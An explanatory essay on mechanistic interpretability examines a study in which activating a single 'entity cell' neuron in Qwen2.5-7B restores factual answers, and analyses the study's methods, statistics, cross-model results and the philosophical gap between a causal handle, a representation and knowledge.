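# What a single neuron that restores answers shows about a language model's knowledge

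## Neurons, interventions and three claims about knowledge

A language model is a program that continues text, and a large one can answer questions about thousands of entities, meaning people, places, organisations and works. It learns these facts during training, which stores them in its numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, have spent years looking for the parts that recall depends on. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. The prompt asks "Who is the spouse of X?" without naming anyone. The experimenters switch on one neuron out of roughly half a million, and the model answers as if the question were about Barack Obama. The same procedure, with a different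 neuron for each entity, works for most of the questions the study scored.

The idea behind the experiment is older than language models. Neuroscientists have long argued over the "grandmother cell", a single brain cell that would respond to one particular person. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) described neurons in a language model that, when suppressed or amplified, change how strongly the model expresses a given fact. Yona and colleagues studied neurons linked to whole entities rather than single facts, and called them entity cells.

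The experiment may support only a much weaker claim than that the model stores its knowledge of Obama in this neuron. To judge which claim it supports, we need to know what a neuron is and what switching it on does.

### From text to a neuron

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. It answers a question by repeating this one token at a time, so "Michelle" after a question about Obama's wife is the same kind of prediction as "time" after "once upon a".

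Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B), each of which takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it.

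A layer has two parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP works on each token separately and contains the neurons. In tests on 100 entities, *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling MLPs damaged the pathway from entity to answer more than disabling attention did, which gives some reason to look for entities in the MLP.

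An MLP neuron consists of two fixed vectors. The model compares the detecting vector **k** with the current stream **x** by taking their dot product, and a simple function *f* turns the result into a single number, the activation *a*. The neuron then adds its output vector **v** to the stream in proportion to that number:

$$a = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}), \qquad \text{added write} = a\,\mathbf{v}$$

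With an activation of 0 the neuron adds nothing. With an activation of 4 it adds four times **v**, and with a negative activation it subtracts. The vector **v** is the same for every prompt, and only the amount varies. (Qwen2.5 uses a gated design, in which two detecting vectors jointly set the activation, but the writing side works as above.)

The formula comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues treat the detecting vectors as keys and the output vectors as stored values. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value favours the word "while". They also found that neurons seldom act alone. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical piece of text activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's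 top prediction for the next token differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

The Obama result is surprising against that background. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron strongly connected to "in San Francisco" to explain how an MLP could store a fact, but adds that meaningful features rarely line up with single neurons in practice.

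The Obama neuron also acts early. It is in one of the first layers, and the experimenters switch it on at the token X, several tokens before the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. Other parts of the model must therefore complete the recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Google's Gemma 2 models ordinarily recall an attribute. Early attention gathers an entity's name into its last token, and later attention extracts the relevant attribute from there and carries it to the final position. If recall in Qwen2.5 works similarly, the neuron helps to set up a state at X, and later processing selects the spouse rather than the birthplace. Even if it doesn't, that selection must happen outside the neuron, since **v** is the same whatever the question.

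### Setting a neuron and watching one

Suppose that the neuron fires whenever a prompt mentions Obama. This alone would not show what the neuron does. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure drives both, and moving its needle by hand does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer to distinguish observing a value from setting it. An intervention, in the article's sense, fixes one variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone, so any change in the outcome has to run through that variable. Setting the Obama neuron's activation by hand changes the model's answer, so the activation has a causal effect on the answer.

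Interventions of this kind are unusually clean in a language model, where software can overwrite one number and leave every weight as it was. The effect still depends on the background. For an answer *y* and a background *B*, one can write it as a difference between two settings of the activation:

$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid do(a = a_1), B) - P(y \mid do(a = a_0), B)$$

Here *a*₁ is the value the experimenter sets and *a*₀ is the comparison value. *B* covers the prompt, all the other weights and the rest of the state at X. The rest of the state matters in the Obama experiment because the experimenters first replace the state at X with an average over many entities. The neuron therefore acts on a state that already represents some unspecified entity, so the fair comparison is with the average state alone, which the study includes as a control.

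Reports of such experiments rely on the words "sufficient" and "necessary". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives working definitions for experiments that copy internal states from one run of a model into another, and these also apply to setting a neuron directly. A part is sufficient if setting it correctly restores the behaviour. For example, if the prompt names nobody and the experimenter turns on the Obama neuron, "Michelle" becomes a likely answer. A part is necessary if disturbing it breaks the behaviour. If the prompt does name Obama and the experimenter suppresses the neuron, "Michelle" is no longer a likely answer.

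Neither property implies the other. If either of two neurons can start the recall of facts about Obama, switching on one is enough to restore the answer, but switching one off changes nothing because the other can still start recall. If recall needs both neurons, switching off either one destroys the answer, but switching on only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR and AND gates, and note that real models contain both.

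They also give a toy example, which helps show what "sufficient" leaves out. A small circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back, although the neuron normally depends on the head and on both words. Injection at X similarly bypasses everything that would ordinarily turn the Obama neuron on, but it relies on everything that comes after. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given the rest of the model.

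For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for three results before anyone credits a mechanism: restoring a part of the model brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect holds on examples not used to find it. Even together, these results are evidence only about how the model produces its answers. Saying that it "represents" or "knows" something requires further conditions to be met.

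### A handle, a representation, a knower

The most modest claim about the Obama neuron is that it is a causal handle on the model's answers, meaning that changing it reliably changes the model's output when the question concerns Obama. Philosophers who explain causation in terms of manipulation have long described causes as handles. The word fits here because the claim leaves open what the neuron does without intervention.

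The claim that the neuron represents Obama is stronger. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation, as philosophers usually do, as a component inside a system whose function is to carry information about something outside it, and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. The paper distinguishes the vehicle, which here would be the neuron's activity, from the content, here Obama. Under this definition, the neuron must do more than affect the answers. Its ordinary activity must carry information about Obama, the rest of the model must use the activity for that information, and it must be possible for the activity to be wrong. If the neuron meets these conditions, the X prompt is a case of error, because the experimenter has planted a signal that the text concerns Obama when nothing in it does.

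Yona and colleagues use "representation" more loosely than the philosophers do. They use "entity representation" to mean the vector that a neuron writes, or the resulting internal state that goes with an entity. This is a reasonable working definition, but a state can meet it without meeting the philosophers' definition, so a reader who confuses the two will conclude more from the experiment than it shows.

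The claim that the model knows Obama is instead about the whole model. It also requires truth, since nobody can know something false, and presumably some protection against lucky guesses. The technical vocabulary makes the step from neuron to knower look shorter than it is. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions an interpretation of the MLP as a "knowledge retrieval module" right beside the formula, which is a sum of scaled vectors.

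Intervening on part of a model can change its answers about a person even if that part does not represent the person. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many separate directions. They found one direction in Gemma 2 that becomes active on names the model can recall nothing about. When they added it to the residual stream, the smallest model they tested refused almost every question in a set about obscure entities, and in another example it refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. The direction works the same way for films, cities and songs, so it does not represent the player.

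A model can represent a person while knowing next to nothing about them. Suppose that all the training text about a minor politician consisted of false stories. The model might well develop a neuron that fires for every spelling of the politician's name, and later layers might depend on it to link the stories to the same person. We could fairly say that the neuron represents the politician, but the model's answers about them would all be false.

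The implications fail in the other direction too. The neuron that Yona and colleagues selected for George Washington did not pass their automated checks, but it would be odd to infer that the model has no knowledge of Washington. The information may be spread over many neurons, none of which would control the model's answers about him by itself.

### Facts, names and knowing who

"Knows Obama" is ambiguous even when said of a person. Benton, in *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, distinguishes three ways of knowing someone. We can know facts about them, which hearsay can supply. We can be familiar with them from seeing or hearing them. And we can know them personally, which requires two-way interaction in which each treats the other as a "you". The entity-cell experiment does not concern personal knowledge. A model that has only text to go on can at best know about Obama, which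 is also how most people know him.

A model can recognise a name without knowing any particular fact about the person. Ferrando and colleagues found a second direction, active on familiar names, alongside the one for unfamiliar names. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the familiar direction and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" the unfamiliar one. When they strengthened the familiar direction in a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the model stopped refusing and invented details. This example is not typical, since the same manipulation reduced refusals only slightly over 100 questions, but it shows an internal signal of recognition with no facts behind it. In the Obama experiment, by contrast, the model produces facts about him although the prompt contains no name to recognise.

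How many facts count as knowing about someone is partly a choice. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and excluded the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model might guess an attribute correctly, or might know things about the entity that they didn't ask for.

Knowing who someone is differs again, because what counts as knowing depends on why one asks. In *Knowing who*, Aloni and Jacinto imagine John in front of two face-down cards, the Ace of Spades and the Ace of Hearts. He wins ten euros if he picks the spade and loses ten if he picks the heart. If the question is whether he understands the rules, John knows which card is the winning card, because he knows it is the Ace of Spades. But if the question is whether he is going to win, he doesn't know which card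 it is, because he can't tell whether it is on the left or the right. The facts are the same in both cases, and only the relevant way of identifying the cards changes. *Knowing-Who in Quantified Epistemic Logic* (2018) builds this dependence on context into a formal logic of knowledge.

Dahl (2025), in *Knowing who and knowing how*, makes a related distinction between being able to talk about someone and being able to pick them out, which means identifying the right individual well enough for the task at hand. A text-only model cannot point to anybody, but it can face tasks that require picking someone out, such as working out which of the two presidents called George Bush a question is about, or choosing from a list the person whose spouse it has just named. A model that answers "Michelle" when the Obama neuron is active has produced one correct fact about him, but it might still fail at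 such tasks.

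## Switching one neuron on: the entity-cell experiment

Yona and colleagues first had to find an Obama neuron among the roughly 530,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B before they could switch it on. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a public collection of short factual questions: 48 people, 82 locations, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films, series and other titles. The list includes Abraham Lincoln, Japan, *Up*, *It* and an entry called "19". For each entity, they looked for the neuron that responds most strongly and steadily when a text mentions it.

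### Finding a neuron for each entity

Some neurons are active on almost any text, so a high activation on "Barack Obama" means little by itself. The experimenters therefore ran the model on 399 generic sentence openings, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and recorded the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of every neuron's activation. They then gave the model phrases of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", using a list of 100 attributes that includes age, founder, market share and main criticism. Some combinations, such as "The market share of Barack Obama", make no sense, but they still serve the purpose of varying the attribute while keeping the name fixed.

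At the name's token they read off each neuron's activation *a* and expressed it as a number of standard deviations above that neuron's usual level. A stability score then combines the results from the different phrases:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A tiny constant added to each denominator prevents division by zero. The entity's cell is the neuron with the highest *S* in the whole model.

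Two invented neurons show how the score works. Neuron A's activation normally averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On two phrases about Obama it reaches 5.0 and 4.2, which gives *z* values of 12 and 10. Their mean is 11 and their standard deviation is 1, so the score is 121/1 = 121. Neuron B's activation normally averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reaches 10.5 on one phrase but only 2.5 on the other. Its *z* values are 20 and 4, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 8, so it scores 144/8 = 18. Neuron B responds more strongly on average, but neuron A scores much higher because its response hardly depends on the rest of the phrase.

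The example uses two phrases because Yona and colleagues did. They list this among the study's limits because it can make the choice of neuron unstable. A third neuron with *z* values of 3.00 and 3.02, for instance, would score about 906 and beat neuron A, although its response is modest. The close agreement could be luck, since among half a million neurons some will have two close values by chance.

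Because the score squares the mean, a neuron that Obama's name reliably pushes far *below* its usual level can also rank first. The score also compares mentions of the entity with generic text, not directly with mentions of other entities, so a neuron that responds to politicians in general could score highly.

Luck can't explain most of the results, though. If the cells were chosen at random, about a fifth of them would be in the first 6 of the model's 28 layers, but 198 of the 200 are there. The two exceptions, for the titles *Power* and *Saw*, are in layers 22 and 27, counting from 0. Obama's cell is neuron 10,941 in layer 2.

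Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture forces the cells to be in early layers. The score might still favour those layers, because it divides by how much a neuron's activation varies from phrase to phrase. That variation should be smaller in early layers, where attention has had little chance to mix the surrounding words into the name's token. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same score finds neurons that are generally deeper and more spread out in models from other developers.

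Finding a neuron this way shows only that it responds to the name. Before testing whether it can restore answers, the experimenters ran automated checks on each cell, including whether it is in an early layer, whether suppressing it damages the model's answers about the entity, and whether the model still produces sensible output. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed. Cells for locations passed more often than cells for people (56 of 82, against 26 of 48). The cells that failed include those for George Washington, Mark Twain, Johann Sebastian Bach, Italy and China.

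### Replacing the name with an X

The injection experiment asks whether the cell can do the work of the missing name. For each question the procedure is as follows.

1. Give the model the original question, such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", and record the probability of a correct answer.
2. Replace the name with X and record the probability again.
3. Run the X version once more. At the cell's layer, and only at the X token, replace the model's internal state with an average taken over many entities.
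4. In that averaged state, overwrite the activation of the one chosen neuron, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probability of a correct answer.

Without the averaging step, the letter X would presumably put the model in a state quite unlike the one a name produces. A neuron that normally works alongside other signals indicating a person might have no effect in that state.

The new activation depends on a strength *α*:

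$$a_{\text{new}} = m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

Here *m* is the neuron's average activation over entities and *v* is its activation when the text names the right one. Suppose that *m* is 0.1 and *v* is 4.1. A strength of 1 gives the neuron the activation it would have had if the prompt had named Obama. A strength of 8 gives it 32.1, and a strength of 200 gives it 800.1, far above anything ordinary text would produce. The experimenters tried nine strengths for each entity (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and reported the best one. "Switching on" may therefore mean anything from restoring the neuron's normal activation to driving it far above that level, and a success at 128 is weaker evidence about what the neuron normally does than a success at 1. A push that strong might also create an answer the model would not otherwise have, which is a separate problem.

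The paper is also not quite clear about what the averaging step replaces. In the appendix text, Yona and colleagues write that they set "the full hidden vector at X" to the average. This would normally mean the residual stream, which also fits the paper's use of "hidden size" elsewhere. Their Algorithm 2 instead sets the activations of the neurons in one layer to their averages, which would leave the stream from earlier layers in place, with its traces of the letter X. Those traces could then interfere with the neuron's effect, whereas replacing the whole stream would remove them first. A team repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two procedures, and its numbers might depend on the choice.

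The ambiguity matters less for the main comparison, which has two controls. In the first, the experimenters put in the averaged state and leave the neuron alone. If the question were easy to guess, or the averaged state happened to resemble Obama's, this would be enough to restore the answer. In the second, they inject a neuron that belongs to a different entity. If any strong injection at X could restore the answer, this one would too.

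### How many answers come back

There are two questions for each of the 131 entities whose cells passed the checks, or 262 in total. Even with the name in the prompt, the model answers only 109 correctly. Yona and colleagues focus on these 109 known-answer questions, which is sensible because an injection can't restore an answer that the model never gives.

With the right neuron switched on, the model answers 69 of the 109 questions (63.3 percent). It answers 2 (1.8 percent) with the averaged state alone, and the same percentage with another entity's neuron. The prompt and the averaging are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the choice of neuron. This is strong evidence that many of these neurons are causal handles in the sense of the previous section.

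Picking the best of nine strengths inflates the figure somewhat. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic, and they call using a fixed strength an important next step. But picking the best strength could hardly produce the whole effect. If each strength independently had a 1.8 percent chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15 percent of the time, far below 63 percent.

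The scoring is a bigger worry. A question counts as answered if the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens, a measure known as pass@5. The model could rank four wrong answers above the right one and still get credit. The first token also doesn't always identify the answer, since "New" could begin New York, New Jersey or New Mexico.

Yona and colleagues note that scoring the first token can understate what a model knows when answers are several tokens long, and that the score can also reflect "lexical priming". The neuron might make words connected with Obama more likely, whatever the question. If it raised "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" together, each could reach the top five and count as correct when its own question came up. A stricter test would check that "Hawaii" does not become more likely when the question is about Obama's wife.

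The study also scores whole entities, using a different measure: the probability of a correct answer after injection divided by the probability when the prompt names the entity. To pass, an entity needs a ratio that is at least 0.30 and at least 0.05 higher than both the ratio without injection and the ratio with the wrong neuron. For example, if the model gives "Michelle" a probability of 0.6 when the prompt names Obama, the probability after injection must be at least 0.18 and at least 0.03 higher than in either comparison. The 109 known-answer questions concern 79 entities, of which 41 pass with a single neuron.

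How impressive this is depends on what one divides by.

| What is counted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | 69 of 109 | 63.3% |
| All questions about entities that passed the checks | 69 of 262 | 26.3% |
| Entities with a known-answer question | 41 of 79 | 51.9% |
| All entities that passed the checks | 41 of 131 | 31.3% |
| All entities in the study | 41 of 200 | 20.5% |

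The right denominator depends on the question. The 63.3 percent figure measures how often the neuron can stand in for the name when the model has an answer to give. To estimate how common such neurons are, it is better to start from all 200 entities, which gives about one in five. That is a minimum, since some of the 69 cells that failed the checks might have restored answers too. The study began with popular entities, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for obscure ones.

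In their abstract, Yona and colleagues write that activating a single cell recovers correct knowledge "for most entities". It does so for a small majority of the 79 entities with a known-answer question, but not for most of the full 200. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they describe injection as mostly sufficient "on the known-answer subset".

An appendix gives a higher count, 74 of the 131 entities that passed the checks, which would also justify "most" for that group. But this count includes entities whose questions the model gets wrong even when the prompt names them, and the ratio makes it easier for these entities to pass. If the full question gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.001, an injection that brings it to 0.0003 reaches the threshold of 0.30, although the model is still far from answering correctly. If the test is the same in both counts, 33 of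 the 52 entities without a known-answer question pass, a higher rate than among the entities the model can answer about. Those 33 passes are hard to read as restored knowledge, so the count of 41 is safer.

The experiment also tested very little about each entity. The 79 entities had at most two known-answer questions each and 109 in total, so 49 of them had only one. For those 49, the study can show at most that the neuron restores a single fact. If someone could tell you only the name of Obama's wife, you would have little reason to think they knew much about him. Yona and colleagues accept that the experiments cover a narrow range of relations, and this is probably the most important limitation for any claim about *entities* as opposed to individual facts.

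### An access point to facts stored elsewhere

Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as a kind of internal vocabulary of entities. In their view, each cell moves the computation towards a state that fits its entity, which gives the model access to facts distributed over its other parts. They don't claim that the Obama neuron itself contains the model's knowledge about Obama.

The reading fits the fact that a neuron writes the same vector whatever the question, and the finding that adding more neurons hardly helps. Injecting the five highest-scoring neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 74 to 75. If each neuron held a share of the facts, one would expect a larger gain.

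Still, the injection results fit another explanation about as well. The vector that the neuron writes might itself contain a compressed set of facts, rather than point to facts stored in later layers. Later layers would then extract the fact needed to answer the question. Under both explanations, switching on the neuron brings back "Michelle", and later layers select the answer. Distinguishing them would require testing whether later layers only read the answer from the vector or add information that was not in it.

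Yona and colleagues also tried to change a single fact by adding a trained vector at Obama's name, in the layer containing his entity cell. They trained the vector so that four differently worded prompts about his wife would produce a different name, while penalizing changes to six other facts, including his birth in Hawaii and his vice president's surname. They present the experiment as exploratory, and it covers only one person and one relation. The vector could also point in any direction, so the experiment tests what can be changed at that place in the model and provides little evidence about the neuron.

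### The same search in six other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba trained further to follow requests. They found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama. Of the 200 cells, 123 passed the checks, and injecting the right neuron again did better than both controls. So ordinary further training leaves the cells largely where they were. That is useful to anyone who wants to work with them, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the tuned model started from the base model's weights.

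Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same developer, is a better test. Its top neurons are also concentrated in early layers. But only 42 entities both passed the checks and had a known-answer question, compared with 79 in the earlier model, and the right neuron beat the controls by a smaller margin and less consistently. Obama was the best-known example from the earlier model. Qwen3-8B also has a top neuron for him, but injecting it had only a weak effect, while injecting Donald Trump's worked.

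The other four models are OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI; Llama, from Meta; Mistral, from the French company of the same name; and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the original Llama. The experimenters injected the five highest-scoring neurons together in each of these models, so the fair comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B's count of 75 with five neurons.

| Model | Cells that passed the checks | Entities restored by injection | Share of all 200 |
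|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

The models seem to fall short in different ways. OLMo has few cells that pass the checks, but injection works for 62 percent of them, slightly more than the 57 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama and Mistral have about as many passing cells as OLMo, but injection works for only one in eight. Each of those two models also has 35 neurons that do damage when suppressed but can't restore the answer, even together with four others. One would expect this if recall needed many signals at once, as in the AND arrangement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

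Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The checks favour early layers, and the top neurons in these families tend to be deeper, so the filter could be rejecting cells that work. Yona and colleagues developed the procedure mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, and a search designed around another model might have found more cells in that model. They suggest that the mix of training data may also affect whether such a mechanism is visible, and they leave open whether their findings generalise to other families. They describe entity cells as reproducible but dependent on the model. All seven models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the study doesn't show what happens in large ones.

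### Answering without a handle

Llama and Mistral answer questions about entities better than Qwen2.5-7B, even though Qwen has by far the most working entity cells. This suggests that a model doesn't need such a cell to know about an entity. *InFact* (2025), a paper about training models to give more informative answers, reports how well the models did on PopQA before that training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly, Mistral-7B 35.5 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 30.8 percent.

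The models don't exactly match those in the entity-cell study, where Yona and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama and a later release of Mistral. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents the Allen Institute's recipe for further training open models, reports PopQA scores of 20.2 percent for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and 18.1 percent for that of Qwen2.5-7B. These are much lower than the scores in *InFact*, presumably because the prompts and scoring differ, so scores are only meaningfully comparable within each paper. In both papers, Llama does at least as well as Qwen.

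These scores are averages over PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, so they can't show that Llama does well on the 200 popular ones. Llama could do better overall and much worse on the famous names, though that would be strange.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B avoid this problem because both halves of the comparison come from the same model. A known-answer question is by definition one that the model gets right when the prompt names the entity. For 40 of the 109 known-answer questions, switching on the entity's cell does not restore the answer. Of the 79 entities about which the model can answer at least one question, 38 fail the test for a single-neuron handle. The model clearly has some way of getting from those names to correct answers, but switching on the one neuron that the search selected is not enough to trigger it.

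So a model can answer questions about an entity even when this search finds no handle of this kind. The search ranks single neurons and tests only the best one or the best five, and Yona and colleagues concede that it may miss codes spread over many neurons. The model might also have a handle that is a direction in the residual stream and doesn't line up with any neuron, like the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found for familiar and unfamiliar names. In either case the model answers without an entity cell, so knowing about an entity doesn't require one.

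Failing to find an entity's cell is therefore very poor evidence that a model has no information about that entity. For example, if a model had been trained to remove private information about a person, finding no cell for that person would not show that the information was gone.

The absence of entity cells in some models does not show that they play no role in the models that have them. Qwen2.5-7B may really recall facts about Obama through neuron 10,941, while Llama reaches the same answers through more neurons.

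## Telling the model's own answer from one the intervention creates

When the Obama neuron brings back "Michelle", the prompt doesn't contain the name, so it may come from the model's weights. But experimenters can also supply an answer unintentionally, by trying many versions of an intervention and keeping the one that works. And even if the name does come from the weights, the intervention may have retrieved it through a process that the model never uses on its own.

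### How much the experimenters could have supplied

One check is to measure how much information the experimenters' choices could add. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in total. Picking one of them takes about 19 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, and picking one of nine strengths takes about 3 more. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 takes only about 17 bits, so the choice of neuron and strength contains enough information to specify a name. If Yona and colleagues had tried every neuron and kept the one that made "Michelle" most likely, their success would have shown very little about what the model knew.

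But the experimenters ranked the neurons without using correct answers, so they put no information about Obama's wife into the choice of neuron. Only their choice of intervention strength depended on whether the intervention worked.

A simple bound shows why this matters. Suppose that a single arbitrary setting produces the right answer with probability *p*. Then for the best of *N* settings,

$$P(\text{at least one of } N \text{ settings succeeds}) \le Np$$

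so each bit of choice guided by the answers can at most double the chance of a lucky success. The earlier estimate of a 15 percent chance of luck over nine strengths assumed that the strengths succeed independently. Without that assumption, the limit is nine times the wrong neuron's rate of 2 in 109, or 16.5 percent, which is still far below the right neuron's 63.3 percent. If the experimenters had also chosen the neuron by its success, *N* would be almost five million and the bound would rule out nothing.

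Yona and colleagues trained a vector to change the name the model gives for Obama's wife. They adjusted its thousands of numbers until the model gave the name they wanted, so their success is no evidence of which name the model originally associated with her. The injected neuron, by contrast, had no target name, so when the model answers "Michelle" again, the name almost certainly came from its weights.

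The argument is a little weaker because Yona and colleagues do not say whether they chose the strength separately for the control with the wrong neuron. If they ran the control at all nine strengths and kept its best result, 1.8 percent is already the rate for nine tries and the comparison is fair. If they ran it only at the strength that worked best for the right neuron, a fair figure for the control could be as high as 16.5 percent. The gap is large in either case, but we don't know its exact size.

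Having few questions per entity also makes it harder to rule out luck. All questions about an entity use the same strength, so recovering two answers is much less likely to be luck than recovering one. Thirty of the 79 entities have two known-answer questions. The paper does not report how often both answers were recovered, and with only 69 successes, each could belong to a different entity.

The automated checks also depended on answers, because a neuron passed only if suppressing it damaged them. A pass-or-fail result contains too little information to specify a name, but the checks could still favour neurons that work by lexical priming. The bound doesn't rule this out, because a neuron that merely primes "Michelle" still draws on an association the weights learned from text about Obama. Counting choices can show where the name came from, but not how the model produced it.

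### An answer through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied experiments that copy only the component of a model's internal state along one chosen direction from one run into another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they built a tiny network that shows how such an intervention can produce the expected answer through an unexpected mechanism.

The network takes a number *x*, turns it into three activations and combines these into an output *y*:

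$$\mathbf{h} = x\,(1,0,1) = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = (0,2,1)\cdot\mathbf{h} = x$$

So the network returns its input, and only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first neuron also follows the input, but its output weight is 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second neuron has an output weight of 2 but stays at 0 for every input, so they call it dormant.

Now suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in the component of its state from a run on 5 along the direction (1,1,0)/√2. The two states are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5), which differ by (4,0,4). The component of that difference along the direction is (2,2,0). Adding it to (1,0,1) gives (3,2,1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

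The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the third neuron still holds 1. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, but the change in that neuron has switched on the second, which no input switches on. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network passes its input along through the direction (1,1,0)/√2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

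They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another by naming the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that adjusts a direction until copying along it changes the output in the desired way. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, copying along the trained direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. After they took out the disconnected part of the direction, it removed only 13.5 percent. Copying the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's learned weights with random numbers.

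The illusion also appears with facts. In GPT-2 XL, copying the activation along a trained direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction or copied the whole MLP activation. They also showed that whenever such a direction exists, some small edit to the layer's weights has the same effect at that token. This might explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

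### The dispute over illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main technical objection is to the test, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to the third neuron of the tiny network, the direction (0,0,1), which everybody agrees carries the input. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying with that part alone, from the run on 5 into the run on 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The neuron keeps only a fifth of its effect, so by this test it would count as an illusion too.

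The arithmetic depends on a detail. Makelov and colleagues' code first stretches the readable part to unit length, and Wu and colleagues write that this would make the third neuron fail by even more. In fact it makes the neuron pass. The readable part points along (0,2,1), and copying along that direction at unit length adds exactly 4 to the output, which gives 5. The supposedly illusory direction passes as well, because its readable part points the same way. Without the stretching it keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, but normalising doesn't make things worse in the way they suggest. (A real MLP layer can write in hundreds of directions, so the test may do better there.)

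This matters for the Obama neuron because (0,0,1) is a single neuron too. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space don't affect the layer's output. Almost any single neuron will have a large component in those dimensions, so failing this test would be weak evidence against the neuron.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the tiny network has no single right description. If we rotate its coordinates, (1,1,0)/√2 becomes a neuron that holds a copy of the input, and the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. Two of the copies cancel, and it is arbitrary which one we say produces the output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the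 residual stream. This seems a good answer to attempts to redescribe arbitrary directions as neurons, and it favours single neurons in particular, since each applies its own nonlinear function.

Wu and colleagues' reply also disputes the evidence. In GPT-2 Small, the trained MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the 46.7 percent figure can be misleading. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a drop of about 50 percent, but the model would still give the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

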